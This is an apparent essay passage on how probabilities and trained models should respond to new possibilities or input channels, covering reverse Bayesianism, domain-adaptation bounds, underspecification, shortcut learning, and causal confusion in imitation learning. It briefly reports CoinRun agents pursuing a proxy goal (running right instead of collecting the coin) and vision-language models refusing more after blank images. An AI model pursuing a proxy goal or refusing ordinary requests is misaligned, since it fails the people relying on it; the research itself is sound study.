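A more sophisticated method doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose that "colourful" means "red, blue or green", and that no object can have two of these colours. Suppose also that a method gives "colourful" a probability α between 0 and 1 (exclusive) when we have no information, and that its answers never depend on the choice of symbols. It must then give α to "red", "blue" and "green" as well, because we know just as little about each of them. "Red, blue or green" therefore has probability 3α, so 3α = α and α must be 0, which contradicts the assumption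 that α is above 0.

Halpern and Koller turn this argument into two theorems. If a method's answers never depend on the representation and its premises are all certain, it can establish only that a statement is true, that it is false, or that its probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Such a method also can't assume by default that unrelated symbols are independent. A method that learns facts by conditioning can't both ignore irrelevant information and give the same answers in every vocabulary.

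Halpern and Koller then consider two agents with different sensors that can both describe the distance to a tree but have not yet taken a reading. If an agent's probabilities depend on its vocabulary, and its vocabulary on its sensors, the two may disagree about the distance. If they swapped sensors, each would also have to revise its estimate before observing anything. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable. The vision-language models that refused more often after receiving a blank image are a practical parallel, though the cause may be quite different. But Halpern and Koller also accept that the choice of vocabulary carries information, because it shows which distinctions the designer thought worth making.

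One compromise is to decide in advance which changes of vocabulary are reasonable, and to require the same answers only under those. We may want to replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but we have no reason to expect the same answers if we replace "red" with "sparrow". Matching the starting probabilities across the two vocabularies is enough to meet this requirement, because they still match after we condition on the same fact in both.

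The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská study a weaker requirement, *language invariance*. In its simplest form, it applies when the premises and the statement θ both belong to a language L, and L′ is a larger language that contains L. If w_L(θ) is the probability that the method gives θ when it works in L, then

w_L′(θ) = w_L(θ).

So adding words alone must not change the answer. Maximum entropy meets this requirement. If we add "heavy" to a language that contains only "red", there are four equally probable combinations, two of them red, and the probability of "red" stays at 1/2. The earlier examples don't violate language invariance because the new words came with premises about the old ones: blue things are not red, and colourful things are red, blue or green. As with syntax splitting, the old conclusions hold as long as no premise links the two vocabularies.

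### Keeping the old ratios

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø suggest a rule for cases in which the new possibilities do bear on the old ones. They define a state as a full list of what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two outcomes, there are 2² = 4 states. A third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9, five of which are new. Columbus, for instance, presumably allowed for shipwreck and reaching India, but he couldn't have allowed for an unknown continent. Adding a third action instead of a third outcome gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits into two.

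Let P be the probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ those after it. For any two old states s and s′ with positive probability, Karni and Vierø require

**P⁺(s) / P⁺(s′) = P(s) / P(s′).**

Suppose three old states have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we give the new states 0.2 in total. The old ones shrink proportionally to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. If we later rule out the new states, ordinary conditioning restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which explains the name *reverse Bayesianism*. When an old state splits, its parts share its probability. The probability that the ball is red therefore stays at 1/2 after we divide "not red" into blue and green, whereas indifference gave 1/3.

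Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about choices. If two options differ only in what they yield in the old states, discovering new states shouldn't change which we prefer. The rule doesn't determine how probable the new states are. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine initial probabilities either, and only relates later probabilities to earlier ones. For someone testing an AI system, though, the omission matters, because the new cases are the ones whose failure rate is unknown.

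Steele and Stefánsson agree that the rule is often plausible. Suppose you think tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, and is twice as likely to be in German as in French. Then it occurs to you that it could be a drama. This gives you no reason to change your mind about the language, so German should still be twice as likely as French.

In another version, you first consider thriller and comedy equally likely, then realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You now think that the language is easy with probability 0.8, and that the film is a thriller with probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The ratio of the probability of a thriller to that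 of a comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.6, and you don't seem to have been irrational.

Their other examples involve new possibilities. When physicists first heard of special relativity, they had reason to revise their views on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. Someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house may be sure the two are having an affair until a third person suggests they might be planning a surprise party.

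A defender of the rule could reply that "the speed of light is the same for every observer" was a different proposition before anyone had thought of relativity, so the ratios between the probabilities of old propositions haven't changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc. I agree, because if propositions change whenever awareness grows, no old propositions remain for the rule to constrain.

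A second reply is that you should have expected an easy film, and hence a thriller, all along, so you are only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have drawn this inference before you thought of films as differing in how difficult their language is. A third reply divides the change into two steps. Your awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and then you learn something that changes them. But nothing happens between the two steps that you could have learned from, so it is hard to say what would justify the second.

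Steele and Stefánsson have also proposed a restricted rule. Let N be the statement that at least one of the new possibilities is true. The ratio of A to B must stay the same only if N rules out both of them, or if

P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

The restricted rule gives the right answers about the cinema, but Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no restriction of this kind can work in general. She compares two cases. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you find out that some coins show Stonehenge instead. With some numbers filled in for illustration,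 the natural answers are:

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

In the flat, the ratio of landlord to Bob stays the same, and the probability that "a tenant is singing" rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the coin, the ratio of heads to tails stays the same, and the lion becomes less likely than heads. Yet the two cases have the same logical form. The original rule fails in both. In the flat, "Bob" and "a tenant" started with equal probabilities, so the rule would keep them equal, leaving no probability for the other tenant. The restricted rule handles the flat but gets the coin wrong. Because Stonehenge rules out both heads and the lion, the rule would keep those two equally likely, making a fair coin more likely to land tails than heads.

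One could add "the coin is fair" as a premise that must be kept whatever is discovered. That gives the right answer, but it supports Mahtani's point, because the answer then comes from knowledge about coins, not from the ratios.

Mahtani's own explanation is that you had an attitude to the new possibility before you thought of it. If the flat looks like shared accommodation, learning of another tenant will hardly surprise you, but if you have visited often and nobody ever mentioned one, you will be astonished. She suggests that these dispositions determine how your probabilities should change. The idea suits a language model fairly well, because its weights already determine how it would respond to a tool description that has not yet been in its input.

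Others have tried to repair the rule or to do without it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original result to allow discoveries that also rule out some of the old states. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can have a rule for extending probabilities to the new set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism needs no change, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities one already had. This fits the coin example well, since Stonehenge is one way of landing tails. It is less clear how it would handle the flat example, where dividing "a tenant is singing" into "Bob is singing" and "another tenant is singing" would keep the total probability at 0.5.

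## Learning guarantees and measured distribution shift

A trained model's weights determine how it will respond to inputs it has never received, but tests on familiar inputs may not reveal that response. Learning theorists have worked out when a model's performance on one kind of input guarantees a limit on its errors on another. Other researchers have changed the inputs and measured the effects.

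### What a test score guarantees

The standard guarantee assumes that test examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. A test score then has a margin of error that depends on the sample size, as in an opinion poll. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, note that with 10,000 test images the 95% confidence interval for a classifier's accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. The calculation doesn't depend on how the classifier works, but it applies only to inputs from the distribution that the test sample came from.

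Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a guarantee for the case where the distribution changes. They call the old distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Apart from a correction for finite samples, every classifier h in H satisfies

**ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.**

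Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rates at which h errs on source and target inputs. The distance d(S, T) depends on how often two classifiers from H disagree with each other on source inputs compared with target inputs. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs in H, is ½ d(S, T), which lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the *best joint error*, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

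To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. When h errs on a target input, either h* errs too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). They can disagree on a source input only if one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 2%, half the distance is 10% and the best joint error is 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

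Ben-David and colleagues show that we can estimate this kind of distance without knowing any correct outputs, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the distance. We can't estimate λ this way. For example, if the inputs stayed the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped in the target domain, the distance would be zero, but any classifier's source and target error rates would add up to 100%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states more generally that even a distance of zero may not be enough.

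When developers add a channel, λ may well be small, because some classifier could handle both old and new inputs correctly, but the distance can be large. Suppose that H contains the linear classifiers, and that z was always 0 in training but is never 0 afterwards. One classifier in H answers "yes" only when z is positive, and another only when z is negative. Both answer "no" on every old input, but they disagree on every new one. Half the distance is therefore 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

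If only 20% of the new inputs have a non-zero z, half the distance is at least 0.2, so the bound is at least 20%. The bound must cover the case where a classifier gets all of those inputs wrong.

Theorists can get better guarantees by assuming more about the shift, but those guarantees depend heavily on the assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines reweighting, the usual correction for covariate shift. It describes tasks that look identical in the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in another.

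### A weight that training never changes

The simplest possible model shows why the bound is so weak here. Let a classifier compute the score

s = w·x + v·z

and answer "yes" if s is positive. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the loss L, a measure of the error on the training examples. For v, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) · z.

If z = 0 in every training example, this gradient is always zero. Training finds a good value for w and leaves v at its initial value.

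Suppose w·x = 2 for some input, so the answer is "yes" when z = 0. If v started at 0.5 and the new channel carries z = −6, the score becomes 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, and the answer changes to "no".

Developers often add *regularisation*, a pressure towards small weights. One form, weight decay, multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every training step, and for v nothing opposes it. With a factor of 0.999, and with w·x still equal to 2, the outcome depends on how long training lasts:

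| How v got its value | v | Score when z = −6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at 0.5, no decay | 0.5 | −1 | No |
| Started at 0.5, 300 steps of decay | 0.37 | −0.22 | No |
| Started at 0.5, 1,000 steps of decay | 0.18 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Started at 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

No test with z = 0 can distinguish these four classifiers. Starting v at zero makes the classifier ignore the new channel. If z is a radar reading and −6 means there is a lorry ahead, this is the worst choice in the table.

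The absent channel may also correspond to a constant other than zero. Suppose the score has an intercept b and z was always 1 in training, so that v and b have the same effect on the score and training can determine only their sum. If the best sum is 3 and both start at zero, training moves each to 1.5, because their gradients are identical. Training has then changed v for reasons unrelated to what z means, and when z later changes from 1 to −6, the score drops by 10.5.

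A vision-language model is less arbitrary than this. Image vectors pass through many of the same weights that process words, and training on text has already shaped those weights. This may be why most of the refusal rates Li and colleagues measured changed so little when they added a blank or unrelated picture. But training on typed requests alone doesn't determine what the model does with a picture.

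### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study the same problem in realistic systems. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on test data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, then determine which model training produces.

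Their first example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only this difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. The share of people still susceptible barely varies in the early data, so it corresponds to z above.

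D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set the fifty models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's ordinary score gave little indication of how it would do on the pixelated images. The standard deviation was far smaller for some other changes, at 0.3 points for altered brightness and 0.2 points for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

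A test on medical images comes closer to a change of sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina, again with different random starts, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between the models on this camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of disease) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 test images came from the new camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a statistical test indicates that it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

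Language models vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a system that scores how similar two sentences are, based on BERT, an early language model from Google. The versions matched human scores about equally well but differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with a gender. The correlation between their associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These models are small by current standards, but the argument doesn't depend on size. A larger training set removes the ambiguity only if it contains examples that distinguish the candidate rules.

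### Shortcuts

In an underspecified problem, the intended rule and some other rule fit the training data equally well. The wrong rule can also fit the data better. D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so a system that ignored it would have scored worse. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a model does well on ordinary test data by relying on a feature other than the intended one.

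Models take shortcuts even when the intended feature would be enough. Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds (y = 1) from landbirds (y = −1) using the score wx + vz, where x comes from the bird's shape and z from the background. The shape always gives x = y. In the training photographs, waterbirds are always in front of water and landbirds in front of trees, and the background gives a stronger signal, z = 2y. If the weights w and v both start at zero, the gradient for v is always twice the gradient for w, so v ends up as 2w. A waterbird in front of water then scores w + 2v = 5w, but a waterbird in front of trees scores w − 2v = −3w, and the classifier calls it a landbird.

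*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses linear classifiers on easy tasks of this sort. It traces the failure to two kinds of imbalance, geometric and statistical, that such a correlation produces in the data.

Recent vision-language models still take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested them on questions built around correlations that mislead, and the best model answered 37.9% correctly. A low score on questions that researchers selected because they mislead doesn't tell us how often a model relies on a shortcut in ordinary use. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measure this reliance more directly, in open vision-language models. They take a photograph, digitally erase one object, such as a mobile phone, and leave the things that usually appear near it. Then they ask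 whether the picture contains a phone. As a control, they ask about an absent object that has nothing to do with the scene. The difference between the two error rates is the model's *reliance* on the scene. To predict the error on a new set of questions, they use

predicted error = source error + reliance × share of questions on which the scene misleads,

with similar terms for other cues, such as misleading text in the picture.

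A model with a source error of 4% and a reliance of 40 points is better than one with a source error of 8% and a reliance of 10 points as long as the scene misleads on fewer than about 13% of the questions. Above that, the second model is better. In a test on new images from two collections, where the scene misled on most questions, choosing models by the full formula instead of by source error alone lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. It did not help on a third collection, COCO, although Mohammad and Younis had registered a prediction that it would.

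The formula has the same form as Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but the bound uses the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in H, whereas Mohammad and Younis measure how one model responds to one cue. Their numbers are much more useful, but researchers must first identify the cue and edit images to vary it. We may also learn little about one cue by measuring another. Across 18 models, reliance on the scene and reliance on text in the picture had a rank correlation of −0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero.

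### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut can affect the goal that an agent pursues. The standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right end" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end.

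In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. *CoinRun* (2023) describes agents that had trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end. More training on the same levels would not have helped, because the reward was correct and the agents were already earning it.

In the 2021 experiment, agents showed the failure less often when a larger share of their training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins elsewhere, so the variation needn't cover every case.

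The linear classifier suggests why a little variation can help a lot. If z is nonzero in some training examples, v has a gradient, and the value that training finds for v applies to every z. A neural network may not extrapolate so neatly, and these agents were trained from scratch on a simple game. Still, the result is encouraging for developers who can include some training examples that use a new channel but can't cover everything it might carry.

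### What happens on new data

All these examples were built to expose a failure. Recht and colleagues instead made the shift as small as they could. They collected new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, and followed the original procedures closely. They took images from the same sources, matched the original years roughly for ImageNet, and gave the people checking labels the original instructions.

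On the new test sets, accuracy fell for every model Recht and colleagues tried, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The samples were far too large for chance to explain the drops. Overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had used for almost a decade to choose between models, doesn't fit the results either, because it should have hurt the newest models most, yet the better models tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

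These models are from 2018 or earlier, and today's are much more accurate. The experiment is still useful for judging how much small changes can matter, because the change was too subtle for the researchers to avoid, yet it lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

Larger shifts come with everyday use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in some way that matters in practice. For each one they compared standard training with three methods designed for such shifts. CORAL and IRM push a model to treat data from different hospitals, for example, alike. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Four of the datasets, with accuracies in percent:

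| Task | Shift | Without the shift | With the shift | Best of the three methods, with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Completing computer code | New repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

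The special methods clearly helped only with the comments, where the training data already contained every group and only the proportions differed. Koh and colleagues selected datasets for their large drops, so the drops are not typical of shifts in general. They left out several real shifts they tried that caused no large drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and the classification of product reviews from later years.

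Later work gives mixed evidence on both remedies, larger training sets and special training methods. Models trained on images from across the web handle many shifts better than these earlier models did. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined why by training CLIP, a model that links images with text, on web data filtered to contain either only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings. When trained on only one kind, CLIP did about as badly on the other as models trained on ImageNet. Much of its usual advantage therefore seems to come from training on both.

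Training methods that make inputs from two settings look alike can also hurt performance when the data contain a shortcut, because they may, for example, align the backgrounds of bird photos and ignore the birds. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), some of these methods did worse than standard training on three benchmarks with misleading correlations. The paper's method, which trains for a range of possible target distributions, did much better on two of the benchmarks and slightly better on the third.

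### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues also noticed a regularity in their results. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old and new test sets, and a simple formula predicted the new ImageNet accuracy from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such relations in many other settings, using more than 3,000 trained models. After stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together, they found that straight lines closely fitted the results for new photographs, foggy images and satellite pictures from later years. For the satellite pictures, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between 162 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as neural networks, and longer training or more data from the original distribution moved a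 model along its line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, so a developer cannot always be confident that the best model on familiar data will also be the best on unfamiliar data. In the tumour task, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports further exceptions, in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. In such cases, a developer who selects models by their accuracy on familiar data, as is common, will discard the ones that do best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that a shortcut in the data can bend the line relating the two accuracies into a moon shape. The shortcut also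 makes a popular way of estimating accuracy without labels less reliable. That method uses how often two models agree, and the shortcut makes them agree more than their accuracy warrants.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data can produce an inverse relation between accuracy before and after a shift if the inputs also contain many features that are irrelevant to the label. A plausible explanation is that the model uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, and that its weights on those features do little harm until a shift changes them.

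The line may reflect the design of the benchmarks more than the behaviour of the models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't reverse the correlations that a shortcut depends on, so models that take the shortcut aren't penalised. This is a strong objection to using such benchmarks as evidence that shortcuts are harmless. It matters less for predicting how a satellite classifier will do next year, since the line was accurate for that shift whatever the reason.

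Average accuracy can also hide these failures. Suppose 80% of the patients at a new hospital resemble those at the old one. One model is right for 90% of these patients and 40% of the rest, while a second is right for 80% and 60%. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 80% against 76%, but is much less accurate for a fifth of the patients. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025) describes a method that searches for such groups and finds them in widely used benchmarks. According to a summary by MIT LIDS, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the models that read chest X-rays best at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another.

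In at least one simple case, current vision-language models' error rates on one kind of question barely predict their error rates on another. Mohammad and Younis ranked 18 models by their error on questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported an object that the scene suggested but didn't contain. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.15.

### Shifts within a channel

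All these shifts leave the input channels unchanged. The weights that process a slide from a new hospital have already been trained on thousands of other slides. When a channel is added, some of the weights that process it may not have been trained at all, or may have been trained only on other kinds of input. Two models with the same accuracy on the old inputs can then respond quite differently to the new ones, as in the tumour task, even when the new inputs do not come from an unusual source. There is no reason to expect the models' accuracies on old and new inputs to fall on a line, and an 11-point drop on new photographs cannot be used to estimate how a text model will respond to its first photograph.

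Researchers have more often tested the loss of a channel. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that combine several modalities, and includes tests with one modality missing, which earlier evaluations in that field had left out. But a model that loses its audio was trained on examples with audio, so training could at least determine how much weight the audio gets, which it could not do for a channel added later.

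Extending a system's input channels can also change which output is correct, so the old labels may no longer apply. Koh and colleagues could score both hospitals with the same labels because what counts as a tumour is the same at each.

An added channel is in one respect easier to study than the shifts Koh and colleagues examined. They had trouble separating the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the new data. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count even for a model trained on data from those regions. A tester who adds a channel can present the same request with and without it, so differences in difficulty between requests can't explain a change in the response.

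## When a new input variable displaces the old cue

If developers retrain a system after adding a channel, training can find a suitable weight for the new input. It also adjusts the weights on the old inputs, and sometimes the system stops using a cue it relied on before.

### A relation that reverses

Return to the forest monitor, this time with invented counts for 2,000 trees:

| Season | Leaves | Trees | Diseased | Share diseased |
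|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Yellow | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Summer | Green | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Autumn | Yellow | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Autumn | Green | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Both | Yellow | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |
| Both | Green | 1,000 | 362 | 36.2% |

In each season, disease is more common among yellow trees than among green ones. When the two seasons are combined, it is less common among yellow trees, because most of them come from autumn, when disease is rare. This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, which Edward Simpson described in 1951.

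A monitor that receives only leaf colour should treat yellow leaves as a sign of health, but once it also receives the date, it should treat them as a sign of disease. Each rule is right for the information available, so if retraining reverses the rule, that is not a fault.

For linear regression, there is an exact formula for the change. Let y be 1 if a tree is diseased, x be 1 if its leaves are yellow and z be 1 if the season is autumn. Let β and γ be the least-squares coefficients of x and z when we predict y from both, and β′ the coefficient of x when we leave z out. Then

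**β′ = β + γδ,**

where δ is the slope we get by regressing z on x. Here δ is the share of yellow trees that come from autumn minus the share of green trees that do, or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Statisticians call γδ the *omitted-variable bias*. The counts give β = 0.115 and γ = −0.465, so β′ = 0.115 − 0.372 = −0.257, which is exactly the difference between 10.5% and 36.2%.

Adding z doesn't change the coefficient of x if z is uncorrelated with x, or if z doesn't help to predict y once we know x. The change can be large when z predicts y well and is strongly correlated with x. In the extreme case, where z is a copy of y, least squares gives γ = 1 and β = 0, so x gets no weight, however well it predicted y before.

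Displacing the old cue does no harm as long as later data resemble the training data. The best predictor that uses x and z can't have a higher error than the best one that uses x alone, because it could ignore z. If a system gets worse when it receives more information, the cause must be imperfect learning from limited data or a difference between training and use.

### The brake light

In *imitation learning*, a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use the example of an imagined car to show how an extra input can make such a system perform badly. One model receives camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Another receives the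 same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the model without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

An invented 60-second recording, at ten frames a second, shows how this can happen. The driver brakes for a pedestrian twice, for 30 frames each time. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes out one frame after the driver stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong in only 4 of the 600 frames, when the driver has just started or stopped braking, which makes it 99.3% accurate. A network that has to find pedestrians in an image could easily do worse. Other recordings of the same driver contain the same pattern, so testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem.

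On the road, the model's own actions determine whether the light is on. At the start the light is off, so the model doesn't brake, and the light therefore stays off even when a pedestrian steps into the road. The frame in which braking should begin had almost no effect on the test result, but the outcome on the road depends on it.

De Haan and colleagues express the difference with *interventions*, in which somebody sets a variable instead of merely observing it. In the invented recording, the light is on in 60 frames and the driver is braking in 58 of them, so

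P(brake | light on) = 58/60, or about 97%.

If somebody switched the light on at random moments, the driver would take no notice and would be braking only as often as usual:

P(brake | do(light on)) = 60/600, or 10%.

Behavioural cloning estimates the probability that the expert takes each action given the observed inputs. De Haan and colleagues argue that, to be robust when the distribution of its inputs changes, a policy needs the probability of each action when an intervention sets those inputs. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can get all these intervention probabilities right only if it has identified which inputs cause the expert's actions.

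The light predicts braking because the driver, whose braking turned it on a tenth of a second ago, is usually still braking. Any input that contains traces of recent actions can mislead a learner in this way.

Correlations in the recordings may not distinguish a misleading new input from the real causes. For the simple control task MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each input and the expert's action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two inputs the expert used, and 0.654 bits for a misleading one. They also tried a standard check for causes, measuring how much information each input still carries about the action once the previous moment is known. All three values fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs was a cause. The check fails because the previous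 moment fully determines the current state in this task.

### More information, worse control

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained networks on five tasks with the previous action as an extra input. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three tasks were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a digit in the corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations but left out the previous action.

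All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they played the game, those that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

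De Haan and colleagues also point to driving results from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, who trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path as well as the current view, and the other did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
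| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Wang and colleagues had occasionally added noise to the expert's steering so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the problem. The spread is wide, especially for collisions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison also can't establish whether the policy was copying its past actions or overfitting to the recorded paths in some other way.

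### Searching for the real causes

With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ hypotheses about which of them the expert used. De Haan and colleagues propose a repair in which each hypothesis is a list G of n zeros and ones. During training, they draw G at random, multiply each input by its entry in G, and give the network both the result and G. This way, a single network learns a separate policy for every hypothesis.

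The researchers can't tell from the recordings which hypothesis is right, so they intervene. They either run the policies and record the reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. They use a linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to a policy's score. With 30 inputs, they estimate about 30 coefficients instead of testing about a billion hypotheses separately.

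In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial episodes recovered most of the lost reward and identified the right inputs. Trial episodes also worked in the Atari games, but querying the expert did not.

The method needs inputs that each represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues blended the MountainCar inputs, so that each number contained a bit of the previous action, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. For the Atari games, they had to train another network to extract separate inputs from the screen. Trial episodes are much riskier in a real car than in a game. The researchers also tested the method only on tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves.

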